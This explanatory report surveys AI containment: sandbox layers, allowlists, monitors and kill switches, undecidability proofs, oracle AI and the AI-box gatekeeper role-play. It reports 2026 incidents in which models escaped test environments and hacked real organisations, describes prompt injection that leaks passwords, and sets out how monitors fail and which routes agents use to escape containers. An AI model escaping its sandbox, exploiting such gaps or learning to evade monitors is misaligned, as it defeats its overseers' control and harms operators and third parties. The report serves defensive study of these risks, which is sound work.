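# Containing AI systems: what it would require and why there is no common standard

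## What does it mean to contain an AI system?

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system's actions and effects within limits set by the people responsible for it. The term covers work as different as cutting a test machine off from the internet, guarding the files that hold a model, and training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents. Many of the methods come from computer security, where engineers have long run untrusted programs with restricted permissions.

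CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers and governments have no common standard for preventing such escapes, partly because they do not always mean the same thing by containment.

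### A coding agent that needs a package

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a bug. To run the faulty program, the assistant needs a package (ready-made code published online) that is not yet on the machine.

The assistant is built around a model, a computer program that turns an input into an output, in this case text into text. The numbers that make up a trained model are its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, which is why thieves want them and why publishing them is a big step. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, whether or not its weights are public.

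A model by itself only produces text. To install anything, it needs a tool, meaning a program it can call, such as a web search or a command line. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the software developer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The surrounding software, called the harness or scaffolding, gives the model the programmer's request and a description of each tool. The model then outputs a line of text calling for a tool, such as a command to download the package. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. This repeats until the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit. The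 model never accesses the network directly, so ordinary software can block a command before it has any effect.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which the harness carries out the model's actions. The programmer's sandbox might let the agent read and write one project folder and nothing else. That is fairly safe, but the agent cannot fetch the package. Full internet access would solve this, and would also let the agent reach every other machine online. A compromise is an allowlist, a short list of permitted addresses, perhaps just the site that distributes the package. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and cyber defence agency (CISA), recommends a strict allowlist, with a monitored gateway for any remaining traffic. It also advises operators to assume that agents will frequently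 find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. The gateway is software and may have such weaknesses, and the package may contain hostile code.

The programmer could also write "install packages only from the approved site" in the agent's instructions. The agencies also recommend clear instructions, but an instruction can't block an action. Pirch and colleagues point out that such text only steers the model's output, and that text the model reads later, such as a web page or the package's documentation, can override it.

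Tests of dangerous skills demand more of a sandbox than everyday work does. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate whether the coding agent could break into computers, a tester has to give it tools like those a real attacker would use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access for this reason and described the results in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people that went well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

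*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a sandbox for testing as a set of eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For the coding agent, U is the agent and E is its environment, such as the project and a simulated network. B is the boundary, here the folder permissions and the allowlist. C stands for the conditions that the tester varies, M for monitoring, I for the means of intervening, such as a switch that stops the run, and A for the logs and other evidence that the tester keeps. R is the residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls. Including R is sensible because the tester must then write down what the sandbox is not known to stop.

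### Limits on what, against whom, and when

A developer may want to contain an agent's actions, the model's weights, information the system holds (such as customer records) or dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking. Success with one implies little about the others, and documents differ in which of them they mean by containment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, includes a definition of containment measures as largely information security, meaning controls on who can access the model. That definition covers restricting an agent only where the risk is loss of control. NIST, NSA and CISA are referring to agents when they advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before restarting one. A company could therefore truthfully report strong containment because its weights are well secured, even if its coding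 agent has unrestricted internet access.

The opponent varies as well. It may be an outside thief who wants the weights, or a user with legitimate access who wants help with something harmful. There may also be no human opponent, because the system's own actions have gone beyond what anyone asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident, an incident whose source is an AI system. They distinguish it from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

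Their definition leaves out actions that an attacker has induced. Suppose a line hidden in the package's documentation tells the coding agent to send out the programmer's passwords, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the agencies count the result as an instructed action, even though the passwords have been leaked. A containment failure is therefore a broader category than a control incident. It is any event in which a system acts outside the limits that the responsible people have set, whether it got past a working barrier or the barrier was missing.

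Threats also change over a model's life. After testing a model, developers usually use it inside the company, before or instead of releasing it to the public. This stage is called internal deployment. The grid below gives an example of what can go wrong at each stage.

| Stage | Outside thief | User with bad intent | The system's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Steals unfinished weights | An insider plants hidden behaviour through the training data | Agent exploits a flaw in the training environment |
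| Evaluation | Steals weights from a test server | A tester misuses a version that has no refusals | Agent reaches real systems during a test |
| Internal deployment | Hijacks an agent that holds company passwords | An employee uses the model for unauthorised ends | Agent exceeds its permissions on the company's computers |
| Public release | Steals the weights behind the service | A customer seeks help with an attack | Agent damages the systems of a customer or a stranger |
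| Open weights | Has nothing left to steal | Anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals | Only the downloader's own barriers apply |

Releasing a model's weights openly changes containment the most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, treats the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the model's safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The top of the grid also deserves more attention than it used to get, because AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A rule that took effect only on release day would not cover three of the grid's five rows.

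### The main approaches

Isolation means technical barriers between a running system and other computers, networks and data. Security teams can place them in the harness, on the host computer and in the wider network, the layers CyberScoop lists in its account of the federal advice. Isolation mainly limits what the system itself can do, and it also makes theft harder. It does little to stop a customer from getting instructions for an attack, because the answer leaves through the channel the developer built for answers. Useful work also tends to require openings in the barriers, as in the case of the missing package, and the system could get out through any of them.

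Capability restriction means filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, training it to refuse certain requests, or limiting its tools and permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, focus on tools and permissions because they think researchers still understand too little about how a model's inner capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They recommend the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Refusals and filtered data mainly guard against malicious users, while narrow permissions mainly guard against actions nobody requested. Someone who steals the model's weights can train it to stop refusing and grant it any permissions they want. Restrictions can also make a system less useful to honest users, since an agent that cannot find security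 flaws cannot help repair them.

Staged deployment means widening access to a model step by step, with a check before each step. A developer might begin with a few trusted testers, then admit paying customers, then the public. Many developers tie safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which they have said stronger protection becomes necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies similar thinking to open weights and proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Staged deployment helps with misuse and with faults that testing missed, because they come to light while few people have access. It does not prevent theft of the model, which can happen at any stage, or control what an agent does inside a test, where the escapes of summer 2026 began.

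Each approach leaves gaps, so developers combine several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this strategy, defence-in-depth, as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain. Independence is hard to achieve, because someone who copies the weights bypasses the sandbox, the permissions and the release schedule at once.

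### Alignment and the regulatory sandbox

Containment differs from alignment, which means making a system pursue the right goals. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft AI, explains "contain" as "secure and control" and "align" as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He argues that a system able to keep improving itself would need both, continually. For example, if the coding agent is well aligned, it leaves a stranger's server alone even when an open network lets it reach that server. Containment prevents the agent from reaching the server at all, whatever its goals.

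Containment and alignment do not replace each other. A criminal can steal an aligned model and retrain it, and Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions might still occur even if researchers had solved alignment. If a contained model is not aligned, safety depends entirely on the barrier. The two also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests restricts what it will do, but it is also an attempt to shape the model's behaviour, which is how alignment is understood in much current work.

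A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The EU AI Act provides for such schemes. Singh and colleagues list their typical outputs as approvals, plans, reports and guidance. Unlike a technical sandbox, a regulatory sandbox does not isolate the system, and it does not supply technical validation. A company could take its coding agent through one while the agent had open internet access, unless the regulator made a technical sandbox a condition of entry.

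### Policies, guidance, standards and laws

Four kinds of document set limits on AI systems, and people often confuse them in public debate. They differ in who writes them, how precise they are and what happens when somebody ignores them.

A company policy is a promise that a developer makes and can revise. The main example is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer links capability thresholds to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These policies can be imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic half marks for defining its containment measures because the company describes them more as high-level outcomes and examples than as precise requirements.

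Guidance is official or industry advice that nobody is obliged to follow, such as the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. CyberScoop calls them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for testing AI. The term "super intelligence" in these practices is the US government's current term for AI and refers to today's systems.

A technical standard is an agreed document with requirements specific enough for an outsider to check. Guidance may later become a standard. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements. Only a law mandates requirements, because it binds companies whether or not they agree and an authority can penalise a breach.

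A company's policy might commit it to "appropriate network controls" for the coding agent's internet connection. The agencies' guidance more specifically recommends a strict allowlist "where possible", which leaves the operator to judge what is possible. A standard would have to specify who may add an address to the list, what the gateway must do with all other traffic, and which test shows that it does so. A law could then require companies to meet the standard, with fines for those that did not.

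### What a universal framework would need

A framework that applied to all developers would need shared definitions, requirements scaled to risk, a way to test whether a developer meets them, and someone with the authority to check.

Researchers and policymakers define the key terms differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns in its glossary that other authors use non-equivalent definitions of the same terms. Stix and colleagues looked for an agreed meaning of "loss of control" and found none in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, where the phrase can mean anything from a skidding car to a leak of personal data. Even the two definitions developed with the broadest consultation differ. The one in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* implied that there is no clear path back to control, while the one in the EU's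 code of practice for general-purpose models did not. If a reporting duty depended on the phrase, the same event could be reportable in one jurisdiction but not in another.

Containment should vary in strictness because a single level would be wrong in nearly every case. An agent that repairs a hobbyist's website does not need the barriers that suit a test of hacking skill, and those barriers would make it useless. Setting levels requires some agreement on how to judge severity. The Singapore agenda lists agreed risk thresholds as one of the needs shared by every area it covers. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to score the severity of its own incidents and leave further work on severity scores for the future.

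For testing, Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about a system is no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If the programmer's sandbox keeps perfect logs but nobody has attacked its gateway, the claim that the agent cannot reach the open internet remains weak.

Voluntary schemes lack authority by design. NIST, NSA and CISA encourage companies to work with independent external auditors, and some companies already use outside evaluators. Critics cited by CyberScoop say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations. Those organisations may do careful work, but an evaluator invited by a company cannot insist on access or order the company to stop a test.

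## Can containment be guaranteed in principle?

Even an evaluator with full access to a company can test only the attacks somebody has thought of. A proof that a barrier holds would be stronger evidence than any such test, and computer scientists were looking for one decades before AI agents existed.

### Confinement and covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. A firm that runs its payroll through rented software, for example, can see errors in the results, but it will usually see no sign if the software passes the salaries to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A confined program can't transmit information to any program except the one that called it. Lampson wanted this to hold for any program, including one written to leak, even if confinement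 stopped the program from working.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program writes something that its owner later reads. Legitimate channels are messages that the owner has to receive anyway, such as the bill, whose exact amount could encode a little of the customer's data. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program slightly slows the whole computer when it works harder, and another program on the same machine can detect the slowdown. Such a channel may be extremely slow, but information theory shows that it can carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

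A program that never calls any other program would be safely confined, but Lampson thought this rule impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative was to find every channel and either block it or let the customer decide what goes into it, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in a system "of even moderate complexity". Where blocking a covert channel was impractical, the fallback was to limit how much it could carry. The customer would then know roughly how much could leak, but could not be sure that nothing did.

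Confinement, which means preventing a program from leaking information, is narrower than containment. An agent can delete a company's database with a tool it has permission to use without leaking anything. But anyone who wants to seal a system off completely still faces Lampson's problem of listing every channel through which information could leak.

### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that a developer cannot, in general, replace the list by predicting what each program will do and running only the harmless ones. They consider superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds, and define containing it as stopping it when its program would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a test, which they write as Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, the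 test must determine correctly, and in finite time, whether running R on D will harm humans.

The proof that no such test exists relies on a result by the mathematician Alan Turing from 1936. Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the test Harm exists.
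2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world, and then carries out an action known to harm people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. T itself can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.
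5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain informally why a cleverer test could not get around this. A program could contain a copy of the test, run it on its own code, and then do the opposite of what the test predicted. Whichever answer the test gave about this program would be wrong.

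To extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Judging the machine would then require judging every possible program.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the system is. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the proof's core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit. The theorem therefore applies to a customer-service bot that can run arbitrary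 code as well as to a superintelligence. It can't show that superintelligence is especially hard to contain, because it applies equally to software that people use every day without disaster.

### Replies to the argument

CSER's main objection is that developers need to check only particular programs, not all possible ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, can still be proved. Similarly, engineers have used a technique called formal verification to prove that an operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. This point helps less with a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. CSER also accepts that a complex system may be very hard to predict in practice, even when no theorem makes prediction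 impossible.

A developer can also refuse to run any program that nobody has shown to be safe. The test in the proof has to meet a stricter standard, because it must be right about both safe and unsafe programs. According to *Intent-Driven Computing*, no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A sound analysis never passes a program that breaks the rule, a complete one passes every program that obeys it, and a decidable one always reaches an answer. Giving up completeness means rejecting some harmless programs. Rejecting every program would be safe but useless, so the practical question is how many useful programs somebody can prove safe, which Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

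Most barriers do not predict what a program will do. It is undecidable in general whether a program will ever try to contact an unapproved address, but a gateway can block such attempts without predicting them. Melo and colleagues describe a general version, in which a filter passes each output to a "judge" function and replaces anything the judge rejects with a safe default. As long as the model always produces its output in finite time, the combined system cannot break the judge's rules. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider writing one the main practical difficulty. A short program can recognise an unapproved address, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every piece of harmful advice. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof does not address this problem, because it assumes that the action in question is already known to be harmful.

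Time limits also weaken the argument. You can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The HaltHarm construction therefore doesn't work against a system that must stop by a fixed deadline. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model meets this condition if its software cuts off the text after a set number of steps. An agent's loop may never end on its own, but a step limit guarantees that it stops.

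A decidable question can still be too hard to answer in practice. One way to verify a model with a fixed input size is to try every input. A 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible values, or roughly 10<sup>301</sup>. For an agent, the input also includes web pages and people's replies, which depend partly on what the agent has already done.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues directly. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but shows that the check may take an impossibly long time and that no procedure covers all finite systems at once. If a system rewrites its own code, certifying the current version does not establish that the next will be safe, and no algorithm can decide this in every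 case. Using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor weaker than the system can't detect every problem, and one that is equally general must be verified too.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any honest checker that sees only a finite sample of behaviour can be fooled by a system that behaves well inside the sample and badly outside it. The proof builds this system using advance knowledge of the sample, and Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that one is likely to arise by accident. The result rules out certainty from testing but gives no estimate of how often testing fails.

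According to Gumbau Mezquita, every containment method gives up the system's freedom to change itself, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. That is a serious loss for someone who wants a self-improving machine with a permanent safety certificate, but most developers can accept it. They can keep a model's weights fixed while it is in use and test each new version before switching over, although this takes time.

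Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues have narrowed their claim. The version they first posted in 2016, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might work, with an error rate that could be made very small but never zero. The Max Planck Society announced the 2021 paper under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the paper's claim.

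There can still be no universal safety scanner, a tool that takes any program and correctly reports whether it is dangerous. A containment standard that required one would be impossible to meet, but a standard could require limits that hold whatever the program does, such as a deadline or a blocked connection. Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that such limits defeat the purpose, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't work under the restrictions that make verification possible. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness that computability theory does not establish.

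### A system that only answers questions

One proposal is to build an oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes as a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. The aim is to keep most of an AI system's usefulness while removing its ability to act. Someone could ask an oracle how to treat a disease, but it would have no laboratory, bank account or network connection, so a person would have to carry out any plan it proposed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable challenges even with a system this limited.

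Even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may have to pursue a goal to answer them well. The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the idea, relays the objection that an oracle must pick out the few correct beliefs from a great many wrong ones, which is itself a process of optimisation. This doesn't by itself show that an oracle would have goals in the outside world, but it does show that removing a system's tools is not the same as removing its goals.

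The human gatekeeper is a bigger weakness. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and talked to people playing its gatekeepers. He persuaded some of them to let the "AI" out, although they stood to gain money by refusing, and other people later repeated the result. These informal role-plays are weak evidence of how often a real operator would give in, but they suggest that a gatekeeper's firm intention to refuse is poor protection.

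Roman Yampolskiy proposed restricting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, which resembles Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possible messages. That is far too little information for a persuasive essay, but also too little for most of what people would want from the AI. A researcher who wants the design of a new drug needs a long answer, and that answer will affect everyone who takes the drug.

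Some long answers are safer than others. If the oracle supplies a mathematical proof in a form that a simple, separate program can check, nobody has to trust the oracle that the proof is valid. No such program exists for a drug or an economic policy, so people would have to rely on trials or on their own judgement, which the oracle's answer could mislead.

### What a container would have to do

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy were concerned with an earlier stage, when researchers are testing a system and do not yet know what it can do. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across most mental tasks, and their example is a system trained to get a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in the game to reach otherwise impossible scores. A capable system might do the same, then find a flaw in the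 software that runs the game and end up running its own code on the server, even with no goal of escaping. A test could therefore be dangerous before researchers had any results to warn them against running it.

They list six requirements for a container:

- It blocks all unintended routes in and out, including obscure ones such as radio interference.
- Its logs show what the system actually computed, and the system can't alter them.
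- It has tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down if something looks wrong. The system can't remove them or study them closely.
- The same inputs always produce the same run, so that researchers can repeat a suspicious one.
- After a test, researchers can restore the hardware to a clean state.
- Tests running at the same time can't communicate with one another.

Unplugging the network cable helps with the first requirement but does nothing for the logs or the hardware. Lampson's problem also applies to the first requirement, since nobody can be sure of having found all the routes. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that engineers could build a secure container by layering existing tools and adding a few new ones. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the field, concluded instead that the language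 of AGI containment was too underdeveloped for practical use.

### The cost of isolation

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sort containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what the system is good for. Heavy measures include restricting the system to a small number of yes-or-no answers and putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. They doubt that a developer in a race would accept such measures, because whoever did would fall behind. Competing developers are therefore least likely to use heavy containment, even though it is the kind most likely to hold against a very capable system.

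Cheaper computers or better tools could reduce some of these drawbacks but could not remove the conflict between isolation and usefulness. An output is useful only if somebody acts on it, and acting on it carries risk. Suppose a coding agent has no network access and writes a repair for a programmer to read. If the programmer installs it, the agent's work runs on the company's machines, with any mistakes or hidden flaws it contains. The programmer can inspect the repair first, but a thorough inspection may take as long as writing it would have.

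Researchers face a similar choice about what information to give the system. Babcock and colleagues point out that researchers can withhold books on psychology or computer security, which might help a system manipulate its operators or attack its container. But they regard containment as a way to test systems and "not a long-term solution". In the long run they want AI that has learned what people value, and the information needed to teach it that would also help it manipulate people.

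## What does it take to isolate a running system?

Engineers isolate an AI system with several nested barriers because each one stops only some actions. They first have to decide what goes inside. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes free testing software that runs only the model's commands in the sandbox and keeps the model and its harness outside. If a coding agent under test deletes every file it can reach, the model and the harness remain intact.

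### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two security principles from the 1970s apply to every barrier. Least privilege means giving a system no more access than its task requires. Complete mediation means checking every action that has an effect before it happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) assigns this check to a reference monitor, a component that compares each request with a written policy and that no request can bypass. When the coding agent asks to write a file, the monitor checks whether the policy lets it write in that folder. The two principles are needed together because a monitor that checks every request still allows damage if the policy grants too much access, and a strict policy can't stop requests that skip the check.

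Agents make both principles harder to apply. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task from a user's sentence, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the user may have no security expertise. Permissions can also combine to create problems that a reviewer would miss by looking at each one separately. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot open sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access to it.

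The monitor also needs protection from the system it checks. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents that people run on their own machines. All four enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text. Operating systems normally separate these functions so that a fault in one does not disable the other.

### The layers from the inside out

The innermost layer is the host's operating system. Its core, the kernel, handles every request a program makes to read a file, use memory or open a connection, and can refuse it. A container gives a program its own restricted view of the machine's files and other programs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a container with no administrator rights, system files that the agent can't change, a cap on computing resources, and no access to the software that manages the containers. These limits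 stop ordinary accidents, such as a coding agent deleting files outside its project. They depend on the kernel having no serious flaw, because all the containers on a machine share one kernel and a single flaw can defeat the limits on all of them.

Containers add little overhead, but even that can be too much for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and proposes simpler limits on the process that are intended to start in under 10 milliseconds.

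A tool called gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real kernel, so that the agent's code has less contact with the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, estimates that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so nobody would notice the delay. The substitute may cause more trouble for a coding agent, because building software involves many requests to the kernel and some build tools depend on details that the substitute handles differently.

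A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still controls only the simulation. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that the code would also have to defeat the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the simulation, to reach the host. The protection depends on the monitor being sound and on nobody having given the virtual machine unnecessary connections to the host. Stripped-down versions called micro-VMs start fast enough for *Tracekit Box* (2026) to give every job its own. Using a new machine for each job also keeps one user's data, or a file planted by an attacker, from reaching the next user.

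Virtual machines are awkward to use when the agent needs a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) therefore uses containers for that work, although the paper describes them as easier to escape than virtual machines.

Network controls limit which other machines the sandbox can contact. The safest default is to block everything except the addresses on an allowlist. This protects other people as well as the operator, since an agent can't attack a server it can't reach. The protection depends on all traffic passing through the filter and on the permitted sites being harmless. The filter in *Steerability via constraints* checks the site's name without decrypting the traffic, so it can't distinguish downloading a package from uploading a file to the same site. *Sandlock* favours a filter that examines individual requests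 and could allow only the download. If the traffic is encrypted, such a filter has to decrypt it first, so it also handles any private data the traffic contains.

Credentials are passwords, keys and other secrets that prove who is making a request. If the coding agent holds the programmer's key to a code-hosting site, it can do anything the key allows there, and so can anyone who tricks it into revealing the key. In *Tracekit Box*, the sandbox contains only a meaningless placeholder. When the agent contacts an approved site, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key and removes the key from the reply if it appears there, so the agent can use the key without seeing it. This works only if the proxy is secure, since it holds the secrets. It also doesn't prevent misuse, because the proxy adds the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones.

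CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from authorisation, which controls what the agent may do there. CoSAI wants each permission to name a particular action on a particular resource, and wants permissions to narrow whenever one agent hands work to another. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, for instance, agents may not delete a running service and must submit the change for review. The main drawback is the labour of writing these rules and updating them as the work changes.

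Shared supporting services are easy to overlook. Suppose the coding agent has no internet connection but may contact the company's package server. That server has to fetch new packages from the internet, so the agent can cause outside traffic without direct internet access. If the server has a flaw, the agent may be able to make it do more than fetch packages. At least one escape in 2026 involved such a permitted service. GitLab (2026), which makes tools for software developers, notes that companies built most allowlists to stop data from leaving and now need them to stop other things too.

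To find out what an agent can reach, an engineer has to trace the connections of every permitted service, then those of the services behind it, until there are none left. One way to limit these connections is to use a package server that holds a fixed collection of packages and has no outside connection. The agent then can't get packages outside that collection, and someone has to bring in security updates by hand.

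Physically disconnecting a system from all networks blocks every attack that needs a cable or a radio link. It does not stop people from carrying something harmful in or out, and in principle it leaves Lampson's covert channels open. The model must also run inside the disconnected system. Most agents call a model that runs in the developer's data centre, so even the sealed environments that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends for cyber tests keep one connection to the model. An outside evaluator could remove that connection only by holding a copy of the weights, and every extra copy is another that could be stolen.

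### Watching a run and stopping it

Monitoring records what happens inside the other barriers and across them. It can block an action only if it works faster than the agent. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic installed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to catch attempts to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI plans to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour in its most capable unreleased models within 30 minutes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). If each reply took between half a second and three seconds and its tools responded instantly, an agent could take between 600 and 3,600 steps in that time. Such an alert helps people investigate and limit the damage, but it can't replace a barrier.

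Tests of hacking ability are especially hard to monitor because the tester has asked the model to attack. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a report from Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for developers, explains that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions in such tests. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Ending the run at every alarm would lose those 100 good runs, while having a person review each alarm first would delay the response to a real incident.

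Monitoring during training can also teach a model to avoid being caught, if the model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training so as not to encourage this.

Someone must also be able to stop the run from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot interfere. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agent products, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four had none, although they ran autonomously. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once, which an operator may hesitate to do because it halts the whole company's work. Stopping an agent also does not undo its earlier actions, such as sending an email.

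### How much a second layer adds

A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two layers fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.01% of runs.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables both, such as an error in a settings file they share. In a million runs, each layer fails 10,000 times, and 1,000 of those failures come from the common cause. The other 9,000 failures of each layer are independent, at a rate of 0.9%, so they coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 of the runs, or 81 times. Both layers therefore fail together in 1,081 runs, about 0.11%, which is roughly eleven times as often as with full independence.

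For a failure rate *p* and a shared fraction *β*, the joint failure rate of two layers is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². The first term dominates even when *β* is small:

| Arrangement, with each layer failing in 1% of runs | Joint failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| Two layers, all failures independent | 100 |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1,081 |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared by all three | 1,001 |
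| Two layers, a twentieth of failures shared | 590 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared causes nearly halves it. It may therefore be better to have a second team check the settings than to add another barrier that the first team will configure. The difference matters in real testing because Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. In 5,000 runs, the independent layers would fail together an average of 0.5 times, and the layers that share a tenth of their failures about 5.4 times.

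A single flaw can also cause failures at several companies. Several developers disclosed incidents that Irregular traced to one flawed test it had used with all of them. Anthropic found that it had largely been relying on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, so there was often no second layer.

The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance. That is reasonable for a mistyped setting but less so for a capable agent that searches for gaps, because a flaw it can find in one run will probably be there in the next.

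### Measuring the strength of a sandbox

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* provides some evidence of real failure rates. It describes 18 scenarios in which a model tries to break out of a container. Each container sits inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from real systems. In results from March 2026, leading models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes. None solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a flaw that was already public.

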